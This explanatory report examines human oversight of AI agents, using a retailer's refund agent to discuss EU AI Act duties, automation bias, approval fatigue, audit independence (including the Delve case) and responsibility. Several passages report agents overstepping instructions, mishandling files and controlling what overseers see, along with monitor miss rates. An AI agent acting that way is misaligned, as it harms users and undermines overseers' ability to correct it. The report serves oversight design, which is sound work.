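Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

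These duties require more than a person's presence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires someone to be able to override the system. But the Act specifies little about how well that person must perform these duties. For example, a credit officer who understands automation bias but still accepts every recommendation arguably "remains aware" of it. Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

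These duties will probably apply to the retailer's instalment agent from December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that, until then, any requirement for real human oversight will come from contracts.

### Evidence beyond a name on a chart

A company can easily show that it has appointed an overseer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways for an auditor to go further. With a checklist, the auditor checks whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. In an empirical test, the overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the auditor measures whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

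The table applies this contrast to the credit officers who oversee the instalment agent.

| Requirement | Checklist evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Training certificate | Officers find faults that the auditor has planted |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Signed statement | Officers agree less often when the recommendation is wrong |
| Interpret the output | Manual on the desk | Officers can explain the scores of ten real applicants |
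| Override it | Button on the screen | Log of overrides, with reasons and final outcomes |
| Stop it | Stop button | Drill in which an officer stops the agent on a busy day |
| Authority and support | Job description | Records of workload, and of how managers responded to past stops |

The checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. Testing takes far more resources, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

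In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists what it expects, including a log of overridden decisions with the reasons, a manageable caseload, suitable training, and reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. A governance platform can supply the log and the caseload figures, but it can't show by itself that a reviewer is independent. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a well-structured record can serve as evidence of oversight, but keeping it does not fulfil the duty to oversee.

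Some companies wrongly believe they already have human oversight. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making recruitment decisions by software alone. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The same imbalance could easily arise with the instalment agent if officers read the files of applicants it recommends and click through the rest.

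### Fifty hours of alerts a day

The retailer's monitor for the refund agent sends staff about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real violations, because it wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions. If a reviewer needs three minutes to read a trace and check the order, the alerts take

1,009 × 3 minutes = 3,027 minutes, or about 50 hours.

Six people working eight hours each would not quite finish. Because the agent also runs at weekends, the retailer would need about nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. They would spend 5.6 hours for every violation they found. At €20 an hour, that costs €112, more than many of the refunds are worth.

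The retailer could review less or review something else. In the table, a reviewer with five hours a day looks at 100 cases, and every reviewer recognises every violation they see.

| Method | Cases a day | Hours a day | Violations found a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 1,009 | 50 | 9 |
| Review the 100 riskiest alerts | 100 | 5 | 6, if the ranking is good |
| Review 100 random actions | 100 | 5 | 0.01 |
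| Approve every action in advance | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Approve refunds above €200 in advance | 1,000 | 50 | at most about 1 |

A risk-ranked queue looks best for a small team, but the figure of six holds only if the ranking puts two-thirds of the real violations in the top 100 alerts. A ranking no better than chance would put an average of 0.9 violations there. Ranking by the money at stake also places small claims low in the queue, so reviewers may never reach a wrongly refused €30 claim.

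Random sampling would find only one violation every 100 days, but it is good at detecting a sudden, widespread fault, including one that the monitor doesn't recognise. If a bad update raised the violation rate to 1%, someone reviewing 100 random actions a day would have a 63% chance of seeing a violation on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. A sensible retailer would therefore spend most of its reviewing time on the ranked queue and some on a random sample.

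Approval in advance can stop a payment before the money goes out, but approving every action would take 875 full-time employees. The last row is closer to what companies do. It assumes that half of the agent's 20,000 daily requests lead to a proposed refund, that a tenth of those refunds exceed €200, and that violations are no more common among large refunds than small ones. The supervisor would then receive 1,000 refunds a day. Working alone for eight hours, she would have 29 seconds for each, and less than 12 in January, when a quarter of refunds exceed €200. She would also never see claims the agent wrongly refused, because a refusal involves no payment to approve.

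### How people respond to bad recommendations

All these figures hold only if reviewers recognise the violations they look at. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined that assumption in 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

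Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. A company can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Officials with discretion often use it badly. London police officers judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, and in doing so treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policymakers often recommend explaining the software's reasoning, but explanations made some people trust wrong recommendations more.

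The review covers older prediction software in government, and it includes some evidence that human oversight can work. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their system's errors. But the general problem applies to the refund agent too. A company usually adopts such a system because it handles routine cases better or faster than employees do, and then asks the same employees to find its mistakes.

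In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group decided alone, a second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

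The warning made no detectable difference to how far people followed the AI. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. This result is awkward for Article 14 because the discriminatory AI influenced people even though they knew about the danger.

But Gaudeul and colleagues don't describe this as automation bias. Participants often ignored both AIs, even though following either would have earned most of them more money. They tended to accept recommendations that suited their own preferences and override those that didn't. In interviews with 13 of them, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment paid participants for how well their chosen applicants performed, not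 for being fair, so an employer that rewarded fairness might get better results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that tested how wrong advice affects doctors, who could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct answers. Completing a course on AI is therefore weak evidence that someone can oversee an AI system competently.

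Experienced people are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

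Accurate systems in real use seem to cause far fewer problems. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, and 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The retailer can't assume that its reviewers will do as badly as the radiologists or as well as the pathologists, so it has to measure their performance.

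### Approval fatigue

Approving an agent's actions is more monotonous than reading mammograms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that people approved 93% of requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to run commands or change files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the share at 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

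Reviewers can approve nearly every request and still be paying attention, because most requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 99.99% of its actions. A better test than the approval rate is to insert a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise, changing the text of one request partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

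The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half. At the testers' rate, the retailer's nine employees would catch about one of the nine real violations in each day's alerts.

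Making fewer requests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

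| How participants supervised | Average requests seen | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40% |
| Approved only what a model passed on | 10 | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

In the second group, the model passed ten requests to participants, including all seven excessive actions. Participants still approved nearly half of those seven. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until later.

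Some approvals in Yan's study were not serious mistakes. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many users would welcome. Yan recruited extra participants only for the third group, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than the one between the first two. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, which may be the most useful finding for an auditor. A survey in which reviewers say they are in control is therefore poor evidence that they are.

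Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habits. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, a user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

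*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even a careful person sometimes can't judge the request. If the refund agent proposes a €240 payment, the supervisor may need to know that the agent already paid the same customer twice that morning. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents mostly control what overseers see of their work, and that overseers need an independent view. The retailer's approval screen should therefore take the order and earlier refunds from the database, not from the agent's summary.

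People seem more engaged when they review larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste more than danger, but they show that users read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A programmer watching one agent can work this way, but the retailer's supervisor can't watch thousands of refund conversations. She could instead review a proposed change to the refund rules, which would affect all of them.

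### The moral crumple zone

When an overseer misses something, the log will name her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it.

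Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they relied on gave false information. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the accident.

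Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that made the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system.

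The refund supervisor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she approves a fraudulent refund on a day in January when she has 12 seconds for each case. The platform's record can prove that she clicked "approve", and her manager can call it her mistake, even though the manager set the approval threshold and left her to work alone. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, warns that a company should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Legal liability is a separate matter, but the retailer can at least make the record fairer by storing the queue length, the number of staff on duty and the information on her screen with every approval. An investigator could then see whether she had a realistic chance of noticing the fraud.

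### Which remedies have results behind them?

**Planted test cases** are the best way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment was a single large test of this kind, and the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which a company deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The retailer could add five invented violations a day to the supervisor's queue, set up so that approving one moves no money. After 20 days, it would know her detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The cases have to resemble real violations, or she will learn to recognise them. Anthropic's results don't show whether repeated testing also improves attention.

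**Protected review time** means limiting how many cases a reviewer handles. The ICO expects a manageable caseload, but this is regulatory advice, not an experimental result. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that shorter sessions would help. They would not be enough, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

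**Reversible actions** make each mistake less harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action, so that people can focus on the actions they can't undo. The recommendation is based on what developers said, and the study didn't test it. The retailer could also delay every refund above €200 by a day, so that the supervisor could cancel a payment after a second look. Honest customers would have to wait, and the delay wouldn't help people whose claims the agent had refused.

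**Authority to stop without penalty** matters because stopping the agent costs money at once, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, relays the ICO's advice that reviewers must be confident they can override an AI system without penalty. In the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines, which suggests why such protection is necessary. The interviews don't show whether promising protection would change what people do. An auditor could look for an employee who stopped the system, turned out to be wrong and still got a normal performance review.

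**AI assistance for the reviewer** has the most experimental evidence, with mixed results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was in general and shown a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average score from three other models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' scores (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

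This is encouraging because the rating gave the doctors new information about each case. In Yan's study, the model passed on suspicious actions with no explanation of why they were suspicious. The retailer could therefore show the supervisor a reason, such as "the customer's message gives a different delivery date". But half of the cases in the doctors' trial contained errors. When errors are as rare as the refund agent's, most warnings would be false, and reviewers might learn to ignore them.

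Another option is to let software make the routine decisions. In the experiment with the testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

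That advice makes sense only if the people doing the review have the time and knowledge for it. Green proposes that an agency should have to prove this before it adopts an algorithm. The agency would justify the system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. Green wrote this for governments, and a retailer doesn't need public approval for its refund software. But the retailer could test its own oversight before launch, using the real approval screen, a normal day's caseload and 100 planted violations. If the supervisor caught only 14 of them, her approval would not be a safeguard, and management would have to limit the agent's actions in a way that doesn't depend on her.

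## Who checks the evidence that the tools produce?

When the retailer plants 100 violations to test its supervisor, its own managers choose the cases and count how many she catches. They control most of the other evidence too. They choose the AI governance platform, decide which fields its log keeps and which payment connections it covers, set the thresholds for alerts and pay the vendor. An outsider has to check the results before anyone else can rely on them, but the retailer usually chooses and pays that outsider too.

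Such a check can become weak even if everyone involved is honest. The retailer may need a clean audit report by Friday to sign a contract. A vendor will lose customers to a competitor if they often fail their audits. If the vendor also recommends the auditor, the auditor could lose dozens of future clients over one strict report. The people who would gain most from a strict audit, such as the woman whose claim the agent refused while she was in hospital, are not party to any of these contracts.

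In 2026 a dispute over Delve, a company that sells software for passing security audits, brought these incentives into the open.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Many businesses won't buy software from a supplier that has no SOC 2 report. The report is an accounting firm's opinion, written under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), on whether a company's security measures are sound. The audited company describes its systems and lists its controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the contract ends. The auditor has to design the tests, examine the evidence and write the conclusions independently. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often of several months.

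Even a properly conducted audit has a narrow scope. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report covers specific controls during a limited period and was never meant to guarantee security.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to build Delve, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous author who worked for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) combined several clients' experiences with an analysis of leaked audit reports.

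By this account, clients could pass an audit largely by clicking "accept". The platform offered them minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents. It could publish a web page listing a client's security measures before the client had done any work. When DeepDelver's employer forgot to enrol some staff, Delve allegedly marked their training and background checks as complete.

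The employer had its own reasons not to look closely. Delve first asked for $15,000 and then accepted $6,000, for which it also promised a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if everything else were free, that would be $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says the employer received only an automated scan. The employer still claimed a full test in questionnaires it sent to potential customers, and kept quiet because it wanted the contracts.

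The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 contained the same sentence about security software and 492 the same grammatical mistake. This shows that the reports shared a template, which could be harmless. The conclusions in the 259 Type II reports are harder to explain. According to all 259, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about 1 in 700 billion. All 259 also reported an absence of cyber incidents in place of a conclusion about cybersecurity insurance.

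Some of the files contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems. If the files are genuine, somebody wrote conclusions before an auditor could have tested anything. But Kaushik told clients that the leaked spreadsheet linked to drafts, so the files alone don't prove what the auditors did before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed without independent checks.

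### Delve's denial and what remains unproven

Delve rejects the central accusation. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* disputes both the facts and their interpretation.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit conclusions | Delve wrote them and auditors approved them | Licensed auditors test controls and issue the final reports |
| Board minutes and risk lists | Fabricated evidence | Templates that customers must review and change |
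| Identical wording | Copied audits | Normal when companies use standard controls |
| Auditors | Foreign "certification mills" behind American fronts | Independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use |

Delve confirms that it supplied templates and draft reports, gave auditors access to evidence through a dashboard, and offered customers a network of auditors. Customers could also bring their own auditor. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of clients had recently used one of two audit firms, but Delve has not confirmed this figure.

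In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve promised free repeat audits, removed some auditors from its network and stopped all automation that interacted with audit work. These changes are substantial, but they are not an admission of fraud. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying the product under false pretences and stealing the spreadsheet. That accusation is also unproven, and even if it is true, it does not show that the reports' conclusions were correct.

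The commercial damage came quickly. The Tech reported that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to rival platforms. The legal position is less clear. Tekieli, in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April, but a lawsuit is not a judgment. The article also treats many of the allegations as fact, and it appeared on the website of a company that sells whistleblowing software. A month later, Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, still described the allegations as unproven.

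### What carries over to AI evidence

The Delve case is relevant to AI governance platforms because of its arrangement, in which one company collects the evidence, drafts the documents and controls what the auditor sees. The case concerned security compliance, so it is not evidence that any AI governance platform has falsified its records.

A governance platform could offer the retailer a ready-made policy stating that trained staff review every refund above €200. If a manager accepts it without appointing anyone to do the reviews, the statement is false. An auditor who sees only the platform's dashboard may find the policy, a signature and a green tick. A tamper-evident log would not expose the problem, because it only shows whether a record was changed after it was written.

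Evidence about an AI system is easier to check in one respect than evidence about a past board meeting, because an auditor can run the system again. She can send the refund agent a new claim, compare its decision with the policy, and follow the claim through the log to see whether the platform recorded it correctly.

SOC 2 auditors need a licence and belong to a profession that can discipline them. No comparable licence exists for most AI audits, and the auditor and client may have to negotiate what counts as a sufficient test. Accountants have at least begun to work out how to recognise audits written largely by software.

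### How accountants look for copied audits

In May 2026, the AICPA told its peer reviewers, who examine the work of other accounting firms, how to deal with SOC 2 audits that rely too much on software. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the main warning sign as identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across different clients. The article doesn't mention Delve, so it shouldn't be read as a judgment on that case.

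Reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether it finishes audits implausibly fast and whether it adapts them to each client. If they find an elevated risk, they may select several audits, often about five, led by different partners. They then compare the reports with one another and with reports from earlier years.

Reviewers often need to compare several audits, because a copied audit can look reasonable on its own. Suppose an accounting firm uses the same text for 40% of its clients and does the rest properly. If a reviewer picks five audits at random, the chance of getting at least two copies to compare is 66%. If the firm copies 20%, the chance falls to 26%. Comparing audits this way is therefore good at exposing widespread copying but can easily miss a firm that copies for only some clients.

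Similar text doesn't prove misconduct, and Delve rightly points out that companies with standard controls will have similar reports. The AICPA's method allows for this by concentrating on areas that require judgement. Two online shops may both require 12-character passwords, but it would be stranger if a shop with three employees and a hospital supplier with 3,000 had the same risks and needed the same sample sizes.

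Reviewers can classify an audit as "nonconforming" if it fails to meet professional standards in any material respect. That classification makes the accounting firm more likely to receive a poor peer review and have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to examine completed audits. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify scheduled reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the lead reviewers early. Subject experts also check some reviewers' work under an existing programme of closer oversight.

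The same comparison would work for AI governance. If 20 retailers with different products and policies all present the same risk assessment for their refund agents, an auditor should ask who wrote it. But this comparison is possible only if the auditor or a supervisory body can see all 20 assessments. A single retailer has no way of knowing that 19 others have the same supposedly tailored assessment.

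### New York's audit law for hiring software

In New York City, the problem was a shortage of reports rather than an abundance of dubious ones. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

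In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Outsiders cannot tell whether these figures reflect widespread noncompliance.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that gives the score and the candidate's interview equal weight can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion or have anyone check it. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool,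 or has decided that its tool falls outside the law.

The published audits also can't show how fair hiring software is in general. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold below which discrimination is suspected. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have repaired their tools, stopped using them or decided that the law didn't apply.

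Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. This is unsurprising, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved. When the state auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, three-quarters of their calls about these tools were misrouted. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

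A similar law for refund agents would fail in the same way if retailers could decide whether their own agents were covered. At a minimum, a retailer claiming an exemption should have to register the agent and explain why it is exempt, so that an inspector could check the claim.

### Can checking become a ritual?

The best-known work on this problem is *The Audit Society* (1997), in which the accounting scholar Michael Power examines how auditing spread in Britain from the 1980s into hospitals, universities and local government. Power argues that audits often reassure people but provide little knowledge of whether the underlying work is any good.

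In this argument, auditors check an organisation's systems of control because they can't observe everything it does. A hospital inspector, for example, may check whether the hospital has a complaints procedure instead of finding out whether patients get better. The organisation then has to create procedures, measures and files that an auditor can check. A separate office may produce the files while everyone else works as before, so the audit barely affects the work. Alternatively, the measures may reshape the work, with employees putting effort into whatever the auditor counts. When something goes badly wrong despite the audits, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

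Both outcomes are plausible at the retailer. A compliance officer could keep the platform's dashboard green without speaking to the people who handle refunds. Or the supervisor could start approving cases faster once she learns that the auditor counts how many she reviews. In either case, the platform would make the ritual easier, because it can produce in seconds the files that once took a clerk a week.

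But routine records can also be useful. DeepDelver could compare 494 reports only because those reports existed, and a peer reviewer can find copied risk assessments only if firms have to put their assessments in writing. An employee asked to invent a test result also takes a personal risk by signing it, which she would not face if the company kept no records.

Experimental evidence supports the claim that audits deter. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and found that raising the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending as the gap between the villages' official accounts and independent engineers' estimates of what the roads had cost, so even false accounts were useful because there was an independent figure to compare them with.

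This is a good argument against abolishing auditing, but it doesn't refute Power. The villages faced government auditors they had not hired, and the engineers inspected the physical roads. Records deter neglect when someone may check them against what they describe, and that person should not depend on a favourable result.

### Who should check, and who should pay?

Several remedies try to provide such a person. AIUC-1, the last in the table, is a certification standard for AI agents.

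| Remedy | Who normally pays | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor with direct access | The audited company | Differences between the platform's records and other systems | The company can choose a lenient auditor |
| Peer review of auditors | The auditor's firm | Copied or careless audits | It comes after clients have relied on the reports |
| Planted faults | Whoever orders the test | Gaps in logging, monitoring and review | It finds only the kinds of fault somebody plants |
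| Certification, such as AIUC-1 | The company seeking the certificate | Missing controls and known weaknesses | The system can change after the test |

Direct access matters because an auditor who uses only the vendor's dashboard can't see what the dashboard leaves out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. It distinguishes access to the model's internal workings from access to material around it, such as documentation, code and the developer's test results. For the refund agent, the surrounding material is probably more useful, because an auditor can compare the log with the bank statements, rule files and customer-service inbox without knowing how the model works.

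Companies may resist giving auditors access, with some justification. The inbox contains customers' personal data, and the agent's provider may regard its prompt as a trade secret. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people involved in New York's audits, found that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The retailer should therefore include the auditor's access in its contract with the provider before an audit begins. The auditor could work on the retailer's premises and take away only her findings.

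IANS advises companies to ask what the auditor can access and at what stage, whether the auditor does business with the platform vendor, and how many clients the auditor handles each year. It also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and looking for the evidence behind them. This check would quickly expose a policy that nobody follows, but it could miss a problem that affects only a few controls.

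Planted faults give an auditor stronger evidence, provided that she chooses them rather than the retailer. She could pose as a customer and make 60 refund claims at random times, without telling the retailer or the platform vendor which ones are hers. Even a friendly vendor could not then prepare the answers in advance or take them from a template. If all 60 appear correctly in the log, she can be 95% confident that the log gets fewer than 5% of similar claims wrong. The test is weak evidence about unusual claims or very rare faults.

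Who pays an auditor can matter as much as the audit method. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

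Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the fairness of a refusal. Still, this evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most proposals to reform AI auditing. Retailers could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund run by a regulator or trade association, which would assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

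AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, works partly through insurance. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of its agent, which the company must repeat at least every three months. This makes the certificate more informative than a yearly review of documents, but the retailer would still need its own monitoring. If a bad prompt change the day after a test raised the refund agent's violation rate to 1%, the agent could commit about 90,000 violations before the next test.

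AIUC also offers insurance against losses caused by AI agents, which could improve the incentives. An insurer that approves a bad agent may have to pay for its mistakes, while an auditor may lose some reputation years later. This incentive weakens as the insurer's share of the losses shrinks. If AIUC earned most of its money from certificates and passed the risk to other insurers, it would have more reason to attract clients than to fail their agents. Buyers should therefore ask who pays the claims as well as who issued the certificate.

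Insurers also focus on losses that lead to claims. They would care a great deal about a fraud that costs the retailer €500,000, but a customer who wrongly loses €60 and never complains costs them nothing, so someone else has to look for such cases.

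## Can responsibility be handed to the tools?

When reviewers catch too few of the refund agent's mistakes, managers will sensibly rely more on software to limit what the agent can do. They may then start saying that the software is responsible for refunds. Whether this makes sense depends on what they mean by "responsible", which has at least four meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In the earlier example of the €80 mixer, the agent refused a valid claim because an engineer had typed 20 days instead of 30 into the rule file.

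| Kind of responsibility | In the mixer case | Can software hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The typing error, the rule engine and the agent all contributed | Yes |
| Having a duty | The retailer had to honour valid claims | It can do the work, but it owes the customer nothing |
| Being open to blame | Perhaps the engineer, or whoever released the rule untested | No, on the usual view |
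| Being liable to pay | The retailer owes €80 | Not under current law |

Something can help cause a harm without being to blame for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of its authors. A bullet plays a causal part in a shooting, but blaming it would make no sense because it has no intentions.

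Duties are harder to hand over than tasks. The retailer can have a gateway check every delivery date, but the customer's agreement is with the retailer that sold her the mixer. If the retailer pays the gateway's vendor to keep the checks running, the vendor has a duty to the retailer, but the retailer still owes the customer a correct decision.

Blame has stricter conditions. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI and responsibility, explains that it is usually fair to blame someone only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. The engineer may deserve little blame if her manager gave her five minutes to change the rule and nobody to check it.

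Liability often has nothing to do with blame. An engineer can be at fault but pay nothing because her employer pays, and an insurer can pay without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook much of what matters about responsibility.

Of the four, liability is the one a legislature could most easily give to software, since companies are already legal persons without minds. The legislature could let an agent own a bank account and be sued. But somebody would have to fund the account. If it held €10,000 and the agent did €50,000 of damage, the customers would bear the rest unless the owner was also liable. The main effect might be to limit what the owner has to pay.

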